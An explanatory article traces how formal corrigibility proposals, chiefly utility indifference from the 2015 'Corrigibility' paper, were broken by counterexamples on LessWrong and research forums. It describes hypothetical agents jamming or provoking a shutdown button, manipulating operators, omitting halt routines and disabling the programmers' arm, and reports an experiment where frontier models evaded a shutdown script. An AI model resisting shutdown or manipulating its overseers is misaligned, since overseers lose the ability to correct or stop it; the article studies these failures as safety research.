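# How formal corrigibility proposals were broken by counterexample in public forums

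## What is a corrigibility proposal, and what does it mean to break one?

In AI safety research, an agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term. A corrigibility proposal is a mathematical design for such an agent, usually consisting of a rule for what the agent should maximise and a proof that an agent following the rule behaves acceptably around its off-switch. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the earliest of these proposals in 2010. Colleagues and blog readers answered many of these proposals with a counterexample, a situation in which an agent that fits the proposal does what its designers meant to rule out.

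### Why most goals favour staying on

Most of the proposals concern expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how well it meets the agent's goal, and it assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of each available action. It scores an action by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results, then takes the action with the highest score. An action with a 0.6 chance of utility 10 and a 0.4 chance of utility 0 scores 6, so the agent chooses it over an action certain to give utility 5. The programmers' intentions affect the choice only if the utility function includes them.

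Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so futures in which somebody unplugs it score low and actions that keep it plugged in score higher, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's shorter version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For the same reason, an agent has an incentive to protect its goal. An agent maximising some function U gives a low score to any future in which its programmers have switched it to a different function. Soares and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agent knows that the programmers intended the different function all along.

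How far this generalises is disputed. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The intuition is that if rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one final state gets 1/2 on average, while one that can choose the better of two gets 2/3. The theorem covers optimal behaviour, which trained systems may not show, and it allows exceptions. For example, a reward function that gives reward only in the shut-down state makes shutdown optimal.

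Philosophers have questioned whether agents will pursue something just because it would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because robbery would damage his other goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much unless one knows the agent's goals. Both points are relevant to forecasts of catastrophe, but they do less to remove the design problem, because a designer who cannot be sure the goal was specified correctly wants an off-switch that also works for bad goals.

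Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out the usual argument for modelling the agent as a maximiser: an agent that chooses in any other way will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss, so advanced systems should come to behave as if they maximised expected utility. That argument is contested, and current language models fit this description loosely at best, though they do sometimes resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that their next request would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) evaded the script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Clearer instructions removed most of the effect, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three leading models by also explaining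 how to comply. The proposals discussed here concern a simpler case, an agent whose incentives can be calculated.

### The shutdown problem and its five requirements

A routine that halts the program when someone presses a button is enough for present-day game-playing systems. Thornley gives the example of DeepMind's MuZero, which has no information that people could turn it off and no way to stop them. Such a routine can fail once the agent can edit its own code. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a program that searches for ways to make paperclips and has an added shutdown routine. If the search covers changes to the program itself, and the program correctly predicts that the routine will reduce the number of paperclips made, then deleting the routine is one of the improvements it finds.

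Soares and colleagues reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers and would now have a reason to search for methods that the definition of "deception" fails to cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent with no incentive to mislead its programmers in the first place.

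The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. The 2015 paper splits it into five requirements on the agent's utility function U:

1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent the press.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
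4. U must give it an incentive to build subordinate or successor agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the utility function its programmers wrote for normal work.

Full corrigibility requires more, such as repairing a broken button or at least reporting it. The authors also called the listed requirements intuitive and said they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. Even so, the list was still in use a decade later, when *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) assessed its own method against it, counting requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5 as met and offering an extension for requirement 4.

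### A model in three steps

Soares and colleagues used a very small model to turn the requirements into mathematics. The agent takes a first action, a1. It then makes an observation, o, which includes whether the programmers have pressed the button. Then it takes a second action, a2. The first action can change how likely the programmers are to press the button, for instance by hiding a fault from them, and the second can be a shutdown.

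Two utility functions go into the model. U_N is the programmers' first attempt at stating what they want from normal operation, and they do not trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use one or the other according to the button:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses the button

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) if somebody does

The agent plans backwards. For each first action and each observation, it works out which second action would score best. It then picks the first action with the highest expected score given those later choices.

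Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can leave the button alone. It can jam the button, which costs 1 unit of work and cuts the probability of a press to 0.1. Or it can behave alarmingly so as to provoke a press, which also costs 1 and raises the probability to 0.9. Let c be the utility that U_S gives for shutting down. The expected scores are then:

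| c | Leave the button alone | Jam the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

With c at 0 the agent jams the button, and with c at 30 it provokes a press. The paper proves that this holds generally. For any action that makes a press less likely but sacrifices something else the agent values, there is a c low enough that the agent will take it, and for any such action that makes a press more likely, there is a c high enough. The agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to change the odds only when shutting down is worth as much as carrying on.

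### Learning that something is so, and making it so

Holding the two cases equal requires computing how much utility the agent would get if nobody pressed the button. There are two ways to do this, and they can give different answers.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's barometer example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, shows the difference. When air pressure drops, the mercury column falls and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. Suppose pressure drops on 20 days in 100, the column falls and a storm follows on exactly those days, and a picnic is worth 10 in good weather and 0 in a storm. Someone who sees that the column is high can rule out a storm, so the picnic has an expected value of 10. If they instead clamp the column high before the day begins, they learn nothing about the weather, so the probability of a storm is still 0.2 and the picnic's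 expected value is 8.

The first quantity is the conditional expectation E[picnic | column high]. The second is E[picnic | do(column high)]. In this notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X) means that something outside the system sets X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. Corrigibility researchers often call this second quantity a causal counterfactual.

The button plays the same role as the barometer. If the programmers press it at random, the two calculations agree. If they press it when things go badly, an unpressed button is evidence that things went well, so the conditional figure is higher than the causal one. An agent can also create a link between the button and outcomes by arranging for presses to follow some events and not others. An agent's behavior can therefore depend on whether the proposal uses conditioning or intervention. The indifference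 formula in the 2015 paper used conditioning.

### How a proposal breaks

The middle row of the table amounts to a modest corrigibility proposal, which is to set c equal to the most that normal operation can yield. Soares and colleagues recommend this for the simplest version of their model, where it works. It is also a convenient example for showing what can go wrong.

The proof may be wrong. For example, someone might argue that any positive c will do because U_S ranks shutting down above carrying on, whatever the size of the reward. U_S does rank them that way, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the size of c matters once U_S is mixed with U_N. The row for c = 30 is a counterexample within the model, with every assumption granted. Few of the published proposals failed this way.

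A proposal can break when one of its assumptions fails. Setting c to 10 is correct for an agent whose prospects stay at 10, but in the paper's example, the agent might win the lottery. If normal work becomes worth 100, or 99 after jamming the button, then leaving the button alone scores 55 and jamming it scores 90.1. The theorem is still true, but it no longer describes this agent. To handle such changes, utility indifference, which Armstrong had introduced, replaces the fixed number with a compensatory term that tracks the agent's expectations.

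A proof may also establish a property other than the one people wanted. In the simplest model, U_S depends only on the agent's last action. An agent could use its first action to build a second machine that has no button, then switch itself off on command and score 10 while the second machine keeps running. The proof is correct, but "shuts down" in the theorem refers only to the original machine, and the programmers wanted everything the agent had started to stop.

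These failures call for different responses. If the proof is wrong, the claim is no longer established. If an assumption fails, the theorem is still true, and the argument moves to how often its conditions hold. If the property is the wrong one, more proofs of it don't help, and somebody has to restate the goal. The last two failures are not always clearly distinct. The second machine counts as a failed assumption if the proposal explicitly assumed that its agent cannot build anything, and as a wrong property if the proposal was presented as a solution to shutdown.

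### Where the arguments took place

Much of this happened on websites, among a few people. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong wrote the *Corrigibility* paper. The first three were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of safe AI. The four released it on 18 October 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), ahead of a workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI conference in Austin the following January. Readers discussed it on LessWrong, a group blog open to anyone, where people with no connection to MIRI proposed repairs and Soares replied to them.

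More technical exchanges moved to the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI helped to build. According to the post *Welcome, new contributors!*, many of its early users came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory. The forum ran privately for some months before MIRI opened it to the public in March 2015 with the post *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*. Fallenstein's criticism of utility indifference was already there, so a co-author of the paper was also among the first to criticize the method it had examined. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah contributed a further variant, and Laurent Orseau worked with Armstrong on agents that learn by trial and error.

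In October 2018 the AI Alignment Forum replaced the older site and imported its posts. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* had argued that a semi-private forum would best serve some of alignment researchers' needs. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explains that everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and that members can promote good comments back to the forum. Academic outlets took up corrigibility more slowly. Thornley's paper appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, and *Corrigibility Transformation* reached ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2026.

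## Why did the first indifference formula fail?

In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues show how the plain mixture of U_N and U_S goes wrong. They then add a utility term meant to keep the two cases equal, and describe two situations in which the improved agent still misbehaves. Both failures follow from a correctly proved theorem.

### How much room a fixed reward leaves

In the plain mixture, the agent interferes with the button if c, the utility that U_S gives for shutting down, is too low or too high. The proof of Theorem 1 in the paper gives a figure for "too low", a value of c below which the agent will jam the button:

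threshold = V − (k × q ÷ d)

Here V is the value of normal work after jamming, k is the value lost by jamming, q is the chance that the button isn't pressed if the agent leaves it alone, and d is how much jamming adds to that chance.

In the earlier example, normal work was worth 10, jamming cost 1, and jamming raised the chance of no press from 0.5 to 0.9. The threshold below which the agent jams the button is therefore 9 − (1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4), or 7.75. The subtraction accounts for the agent bearing the cost of jamming even when nobody would have pressed. Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for actions that make a press more likely. By the same algebra, the agent provokes a press above 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25, it leaves the button alone.

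That margin is comfortable only because manipulation carries a large penalty. If the penalty for jamming and provoking is 0.01 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.98 and 10.003. The paper notes in a footnote that a roughly correct c may be enough when the penalty is large, but that c must be closer to the exact value as the penalty shrinks. A very capable agent would presumably find ways to influence its programmers with little penalty, so a rough value is least adequate for the agents of most concern in the paper. The correct value also changes whenever the agent's prospects change, as in the lottery case.

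### A payment that adjusts itself

The authors' remedy adapts a technique from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, a paper about agents that learn their values as they go and so have a motive to manipulate what they learn. Instead of fixing c in advance, the design adds a compensatory term, f, whenever somebody presses the button:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

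U = U_S + f(a1) if somebody does

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

The "; a1" means that the agent calculates the expectation assuming it has taken first action a1. The first term of f is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect from normal operation if the button stayed unpressed. The second term is a penalty equal to what it expects from shutting down.

The term f depends only on the agent's first action. By the time the agent chooses its second action, f is a fixed number that raises or lowers every option equally, so it can't change which option is best. The definition therefore avoids circularity, even though what the agent expects to get depends on its later choices, which depend on U, which contains f. After a press, the agent does whatever scores highest under U_S. This is Theorem 3, and it meets the first of the five requirements, that the agent shuts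 down on command.

Suppose U_S gives 3 for shutting down. If the agent leaves the button alone, normal work is worth 10, so f is 10 − 3 = 7 and a press is also worth 3 + 7 = 10. If it jams the button, normal work is worth 9, so f is 9 − 3 = 6 and both cases are worth 9. If it wins the lottery and normal work becomes worth 100, f rises to 97 and the cases are still equal, so nobody has to guess the right reward in advance.

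### How the button drops out of the calculation

Let p be the chance of a press after action a1. The agent's expected score is the average of the two cases:

E[U; a1] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a1] + p × (E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1))

Now replace f(a1) with its definition. It contains −E[U_S | pressed; a1], which cancels the E[U_S | pressed; a1] already in the bracket. All that remains in the bracket is E[U_N | not pressed; a1], so the two cases are equal and the weights add up to 1:

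E[U; a1] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a1] + p × E[U_N | not pressed; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1]

Both p and U_S no longer appear, so the agent chooses its first action to maximise the expected value of U_N given that nobody presses the button (Theorem 4). Equivalently, until it sees whether somebody has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will (Theorem 5).

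In the running example, the agent scores 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 for jamming it or provoking a press, however likely a press is. It therefore no longer gains from the manipulation that broke the plain mixture.

The theorem requires that, whatever the agent does, the button has some chance of being pressed and some chance of not being pressed. Otherwise one of the expectations in f is undefined. For example, if an action made a press certain, there would be no "not pressed" case from which to compute the bonus. The 2015 paper leaves this condition implicit, but Carey and Everitt (2023) state it in *Human Control*, a later formal comparison of shutdown methods.

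Theorem 4 also does not rule out manipulation as a side effect. The agent won't sacrifice utility to change the odds of a button press, but it may change them while pursuing something else. Carey and Everitt construct a case with an operator who wants the agent to shut down half the time. The operator asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask. Manipulation raises the agent's normal score, so the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, where 0 is neutral.

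### The coin and the arm

A coin-toss example shows that the formula fails requirement 3, that the agent must not cause a press. The agent will observe whether the button has been pressed and how a fair coin has landed. U_N gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent cannot influence the coin, but it can either watch or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin comes up tails.

If the agent only watches, an unpressed button carries no information about the coin:

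E[U_N | not pressed; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin comes up heads:

E[U_N | not pressed; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

Theorem 4 implies that the agent compares 5 with 10 and builds the arm. The coin still comes up tails half the time, and when it does, the agent shuts itself down for no reason its programmers would recognise.

The extra 5 comes from the compensatory term. Suppose again that U_S gives 3 for shutting down. With the arm in place, f is 10 − 3 = 7. On heads, nothing presses the button and the agent scores 10. On tails, the arm presses it and the agent scores 3 + 7, which is also 10. Without the arm, the agent would have scored 0 on tails. The formula calculates the compensation from the heads cases and adds it in the tails cases. The agent would even give up normal work to arrange this, because an arm that took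 4 off its score would still leave it with 6, against 5 for watching.

The paper calls this managing the news. The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who objects in *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981) that decision theories that ignore causation can recommend "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that people should choose acts that indicate good outcomes according to evidential decision theory, but acts that bring about good outcomes according to causal decision theory.

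The comparison with evidential decision theory is helpful but not exact, and the paper says only that the behaviour is reminiscent of it. The agent can know that the arm has no effect on the coin toss and still build it, because under this utility function the arm raises its expected score to 10. A strict causal decision theorist with the same utility function would build it too, so giving the agent a better decision theory would not be enough to solve the problem. The payment rule has to change, because it contains the faulty conditioning.

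In a toy world with one coin, a needless shutdown does little harm, but the same reasoning also favours terrible bets. Suppose the agent has safe work worth 10, and can instead stake everything on a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise. An ordinary U_N maximiser values the gamble at 0.1 and refuses it. The indifferent agent can add an arm that presses the button if the gamble fails. If the button is unpressed, the gamble must have succeeded, so the agent values the gamble with the arm at 100 and accepts it. In 999 cases out of 1,000, it loses everything and shuts down. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to destructive acts after every bad outcome, so that the programmers press the button.

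The formula can also give the agent an incentive to prevent a press, which seems worse. Suppose U_N mistakenly gives 100 for an outcome that the programmers would regard as an emergency, and 10 for an ordinary one. The two are equally likely, and the programmers will press the button in the emergency. The button then stays unpressed only in the ordinary outcome, so the agent's score is 10. If the agent could stop the programmers from reacting, the button would stay unpressed in both cases and the score would average 55. The agent would therefore sacrifice up to 45 units of normal work to change how its programmers respond. This violates requirement 2, which forbids incentives to prevent a press, in the kind of situation the programmers wanted the button for.

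This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which is introduced with the claim that the agent will give up no value to alter the probability of a press. The theorem measures an action's value over the cases where the button stays unpressed. In the plain mixture, the agent observed only whether somebody had pressed the button, so this value was a single number that the agent couldn't improve by choosing when presses happened. In the larger model, the agent also observes things like coins, so the value becomes an average over all the observations in which the button stays unpressed. The agent is indifferent to how often presses happen, but it can raise this average by making them coincide with bad observations. The arm is a gain of 5 by this measure, so it isn't one of the loss-making manipulations that the theorem rules out.

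### Machinery that ignores the button

The other failure concerns requirement 4, that anything the agent builds should also obey shutdown commands. In the paper's example, an agent starting a construction project will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can include or omit a routine that brings the machines to a safe halt when somebody presses the button.

For example, suppose the routine reduces normal work by 0.01 units, and that after a press, U_S is 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if the machines keep running.

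| | With the halt routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, button unpressed | 9.99 | 10 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensatory term f | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total score after a press | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent leaves the routine out. If the button is then pressed, the agent loses 1,000 units of U_S, but f is larger by the same 1,000, and it also keeps the 0.01 it saved. Theorem 6 generalizes this to any two actions. The agent takes the one that is better for normal work, however slightly, no matter how much worse it is in a shutdown. This follows from Theorem 4, which shows that U_S does not affect the agent's choice of first action, so making the penalties in U_S harsher has no effect.

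The formula failed because of the minus sign in front of E[U_S | pressed; a1]. Arbital draws the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", and also considers an agent that makes many choices over time and keeps recalculating the compensation term. If the agent's utility function doesn't allow for those recalculations, the agent will disapprove of its future versions, which will use a different term. If the function does allow for them, the cancellation returns, and anything that makes a future shutdown go badly also makes the future compensation term larger.

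In a talk transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky describes the cancellation as an equal and opposite reaction and compares the button to a switch connected to dead code, code that never runs. An agent that plans as though nobody will ever press the button has no reason to keep that code. Soares makes the same point in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, saying the system would approve an update that deleted every reference to the button, or build subagents that ignored it.

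Keeping a shutdown button usually takes almost no resources, but even a small gain from removing it can matter. If keeping the button takes no resources at all, the agent is indifferent and might keep it or not. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that an AI system might reuse the button's physical or computational resources for something else. Any halt routine also takes some time to write and some computing power to run, and the paper explicitly says that the agent will not accept either burden.

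The formula does work for some agents. Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent using it obeys the shutdown instructions it receives, and the outcome is safe for the human. One assumption is that whatever the agent does first in pursuing its normal goal, it will still be able to shut everything down afterwards. Another is that pursuing that goal leaves the human able to recognise when a shutdown is needed. A program that can't build anything or alter itself could meet the first assumption, but the agents discussed in the 2015 paper, which write software and construct other agents, would not.

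### What the authors thought they could repair

Soares and colleagues judged the two failures differently. They thought the arm problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned counterfactually about the button instead of conditioning on it. An agent that ranked its first actions by E[U_N | do(not pressed)] would imagine something holding the button up while the coin fell as usual. Tails would keep its probability of 0.5, so building the arm and watching would both score 5, and the agent would have no reason to build the arm.

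"Corrigibility" left the details of a causal version to future work. Suppose a designer only replaces the conditional expectations in f with causal ones. On heads, nothing presses the button and the agent still scores 10. On tails, the arm presses it and the agent receives 5 in compensation. Using the arm is therefore worth 7.5 on average, compared with 5 for watching. The compensation should depend on the coin having come up tails, but the causal expectation averages over both sides. Commenters on LessWrong soon proposed more careful versions.

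The difference between conditioning and intervening is easy to miss, even in formal work. Carey and Everitt say that an agent using utility indifference has no incentive to control the shutdown instruction, because it imagines that its first action does not influence the instruction. That is true of an agent that intervenes, but their algorithm for utility indifference uses conditional expectations, as the 2015 formula does, and an agent following it would build the arm.

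The paper predicted that the machinery problem would be harder to solve. It described compensating the agent for making shutdown worse as close to the core of the balancing method, so the compensation could not be removed as a separate defect. Armstrong's version of indifference, which ties the switch to a random event, avoids this failure, but the paper says it still makes agents act on what amount to false beliefs and take bad gambles. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) also warns that the paper's formula does not exactly match Armstrong's approach, so refuting that formula did not refute every form of indifference.

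Two of the requirements also conflict. Requirement 5 asks the agent to maximise U_N when shutdown is not at issue. If that means acting exactly like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the button, the agent has to leave out the halt routine, because a real U_N maximiser would save the 0.01. On this reading the formula meets requirement 5, but leaving out the routine means it cannot meet requirement 4. An agent has to give up some normal work to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and the authors did not know how much. They rejected "at all costs" because an agent with that instruction could spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

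Even with a good answer to that question, the programmers would still have to write U_S. Soares and colleagues assumed that a suitable function was already available, and they admit that this is unrealistic. If the shutdown command arrives in the middle of a construction project, stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the half-finished building could keep parts of the agent running for days. They thought it possible that no simple combination of U_N and U_S in the form they had tried could satisfy all five requirements, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

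## What did blog commenters repair, and how was the repair broken?

*Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014) announced the *Corrigibility* paper on LessWrong on 20 October, two days after MIRI released it. So8res is Nate Soares's username, and FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older term for safe and beneficial AI. In the comments, two readers, Karl and lackofcheese, worked out a design that gives the agent a reason to keep the halt routine but no reason to build the button-pressing arm. Soares rewrote the design using causal counterfactuals, and Armstrong then found a deal that exploits the rewritten version.

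### Compensation for the coin that actually fell

In the coin example, the 2015 formula pays the agent on tails as if the coin had landed heads. Karl proposed calculating the compensation from whatever the agent actually observes. The comment as posted swaps the two cases, so that the shutdown line applies when nobody presses the button, but Karl's explanation makes the intended order clear:

U = U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses the button

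U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1, o) − g(a1, o) if somebody does

Here f(a1, o) is the highest U_N score the agent could still get after first action a1 and observation o, and g(a1, o) is the same maximum for U_S. Neither depends on the second action, so the agent still shuts down after a press. Its U_S score then equals g, so the two cancel and leave f, which is exactly what the agent would have scored by ignoring the button.

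If the agent builds the arm and the coin comes up tails, f is now 0, because normal work would have been worth nothing on tails. The arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, or less if building it uses up any utility.

Karl's formula also removes the agent's incentive to stop the programmers from reacting to an emergency that U_N mistakenly values at 100. The agent scores 100 in the emergency even when they press the button, so its average score is 55 whether or not it interferes.

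Another reader, interstice, asked how this differed from indifference. Karl answered that the 2015 agent plans as though nobody will press the button, whereas the new agent plans as though a press won't make it shut down. The new assumption is also false, but it doesn't distort the odds of the coin toss. The agent still fails requirement 4, because it plans to keep working after a press and so leaves out the unneeded halt routine to save 0.01 units of work.

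### An assumed chance of shutdown

lackofcheese wanted the agent to value its ability to shut down. Their first attempt added the expected value of a shutdown to the agent's score when the button stays unpressed, instead of subtracting it after a press. The resulting agent chooses the first action that maximises

E[U_N | not pressed; a1] + E[U_S | pressed; a1]

Since the halt routine raises the second expectation, the agent includes it. Karl objected that the agent would still cause presses after news that is bad according to U_N, and would now also prevent presses after news that is bad according to U_S. Suppose a crane is loaded half the time, and U_S gives −20 for stopping it while it is loaded and 0 for stopping it while it is empty. If presses come at random, the second expectation is −10. A device that jams the button whenever the crane is loaded raises the expectation to 0, so the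 agent builds the device. lackofcheese accepted the objection and edited the comment to say that the proposal failed requirements 2 and 3.

Their next version combined Karl's idea with a constant p, chosen in advance between 0 and 1:

U = (1 − p) × U_N(a1, o, a2) + p × g(a1, o) if nobody presses the button

U = p × U_S(a1, o, a2) + (1 − p) × f(a1, o) if somebody does

The agent works normally unless somebody presses the button, in which case it shuts down. Its total is (1 − p) × f + p × g in both cases. As long as U_N and U_S assign no value to the press itself, the agent can't gain by causing or preventing one. It plans as though it will have to shut down with probability p, whatever the real probability is.

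With p at 0.1 and U_S giving 3 for shutting down, the agent scores 9.3 on heads and 0.3 on tails. The average is 4.8 whether it builds the arm or watches. The construction example now comes out differently, though:

| | Normal work (U_N) | Shutdown (U_S) | Score with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the halt routine | 9.99 | 0 | 8.991 |
| Without it | 10 | −1,000 | −91 |

The agent writes the routine, and would write it for any p above about 1 in 100,000. As p approaches 0, its choices of first action approach those of Karl's agent.

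The constant also determines how much normal work an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour, which the paper left open. At p = 0.1, the agent will sacrifice one unit of U_N to save anything over nine units of U_S. lackofcheese saw that this causes trouble when the stakes are large. An AI might decide that it has to take over the world in order to save it, start building an army of subagents, and conclude that making them obey shutdown commands would put the plan at too much risk. If leaving out the halt routines gains it 100,000 units of U_N, a penalty of 1,000 won't deter it, because the penalty would have to exceed 900,000. Scaling up all of U_S would make shutdown considerations dominate the agent's everyday decisions. lackofcheese thought a well-designed U_S could instead penalise large failures more heavily than small ones. That may be right, but nobody knew how to write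 U_S even without this extra requirement.

The constant p doesn't answer an objection that a reader called V_V raised against the original formula. Suppose the programmers press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, and the agent makes paperclips. It may take the arm apart for the metal, with no intention of resisting shutdown. Soares replied that the paper's halt-routine theorem already describes this, but V_V pointed out that the agent can take the arm apart without building a successor. The repaired agent would also do this, even for one extra paperclip, because its score doesn't depend on whether anybody can reach the button and it could still shut down cleanly if somebody pressed it.

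### The version with do(pressed)

Soares thanked lackofcheese and remarked that MIRI had already found something similar but had not published it. He agreed that the agent should optimise for both cases as if the probability of a press were fixed, and suggested achieving this by intervening on the button:

U = U_N(a1, o, a2) + E[U_S | do(pressed)] if nobody presses the button

U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + E[U_N | do(not pressed)] if somebody does

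The constant p is no longer needed because scaling U_S has the same effect. A designer who wants shutdown to count twice as much can double U_S. The method seemed to Soares to satisfy all the requirements in the paper, but he wasn't confident, because he and his colleagues had taken a while to notice the problem of managing the news in their first version. He asked whether anyone could find flaws in it.

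One weakness is that the notation is ambiguous. Suppose the agent has built the arm and the coin has come up tails. If E[U_N | do(not pressed)] keeps the coin at tails, the compensation is 0 and the agent gains nothing from the arm, as in Karl's version. Soares probably meant this, because he endorsed lackofcheese's condition that the two cases be compared for the same action and observation. But when he later wrote the formula out in full, he calculated the expectation from the agent's beliefs before its observation. That expectation averages over heads and tails, so the compensation on tails is 5. With U_S giving 3, building the arm then scores 13 on heads and 8 on tails, an average of 10.5, while watching scores 13 and 3, an average of 8, so the agent builds the arm again. Nobody in the thread raised this, and the discussion turned to a different weakness.

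### The blackmail counterexample

Armstrong asked what it means to suppose that an observation doesn't count as a press. It could mean that whoever wrote the list of observations that count decided differently that day. He then adapted a blackmail problem he credited to Benja Fallenstein.

In Armstrong's example, the button will certainly be pressed and the agent's second action makes no difference. U_N is 0 unless the agent accepts a deal, under which it loses 1 unit of U_N now and gains 2 units if the button is not pressed. Since the button will be pressed, accepting loses 1 unit. Whether the agent counts the deal as a loss depends on how the other party words the condition.

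Soares made the distinction precise by splitting the observation into a button variable, which says "pressed" or "not pressed", and everything else the agent observes, including what the humans physically do. The intervention changes only the button variable. With U_S again at 3, the agent's calculation is:

| | U_N in reality | Compensation, E[U_N given do(not pressed)] | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
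| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Accept: 2 units if the humans don't press | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Accept: 2 units if the variable says "not pressed" | −1 | +1 | 4 |

An intervention changes a variable and whatever that variable affects, but not its causes. The humans' action is a cause of the button variable, so when the agent imagines setting the variable to "not pressed", it still imagines them pressing the button. A deal that depends on their action would then pay nothing, so the agent refuses it. If the deal depends on the variable instead, the payout is one of the variable's effects, so the agent imagines receiving 2 units for its 1 and accepts. Similarly, clamping a barometer's column high would win a bet on its height.

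The agent values this deal at +1 no matter how likely a press is. Anyone who knows that a press is coming could therefore take 1,000 units from it by promising 1,001 if the variable is "not pressed". "Blackmail" is a misleading name for this, since nobody threatens the agent, and Armstrong noted that it probably needed a better word. The repair had relied on the unstated assumption that nothing outside the agent responds to the button variable.

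Karl's formula isn't vulnerable to this particular deal, because it uses the value of U_N for the actual observation, and in that case the other party pays nothing. But it is vulnerable to a similar deal. Suppose the other party promises 2 units if the agent carries on working after a press. The term f is calculated as if the agent will do that, which gives the deal a value of +1. The agent pays 1 unit, somebody presses the button, and the agent shuts down without collecting. The version with the constant p has the same problem. Each of these agents plans on a false assumption, and somebody who knows the assumption can sell it a bet.

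### The hacky fix and the remaining worries

Soares conceded, "Yep, it's blackmailable. Nice catch." He wrote that the intuitive fix was to stop the button variable from being a cause of anything in the agent's model of the world. The agent would then act as if it didn't believe the other party could observe the variable, so it would value the deal at −1 and refuse it. He thought this would be really difficult to set up and called it "horribly hacky".

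The fix could also undo part of the repair. The agent includes the halt routine because it imagines the machines stopping under do(pressed). If the button variable has no effects in its model, the imagined machines keep running with or without the routine, so E[U_S | do(pressed)] no longer gives the agent a reason to include it. A designer would have to remove only some of the button's effects from the model.

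Armstrong looked for a way to recognise such deals instead. This one is unusual in that it exists only because of how the agent's algorithm works, but he thought a rule against all deals of that kind would be too rigid. He suggested that a probabilistic version of the rule might work, and the exchange ended there. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* later showed that deals aimed at the button variable were not the only difficulty with imagining it separately from what people do.

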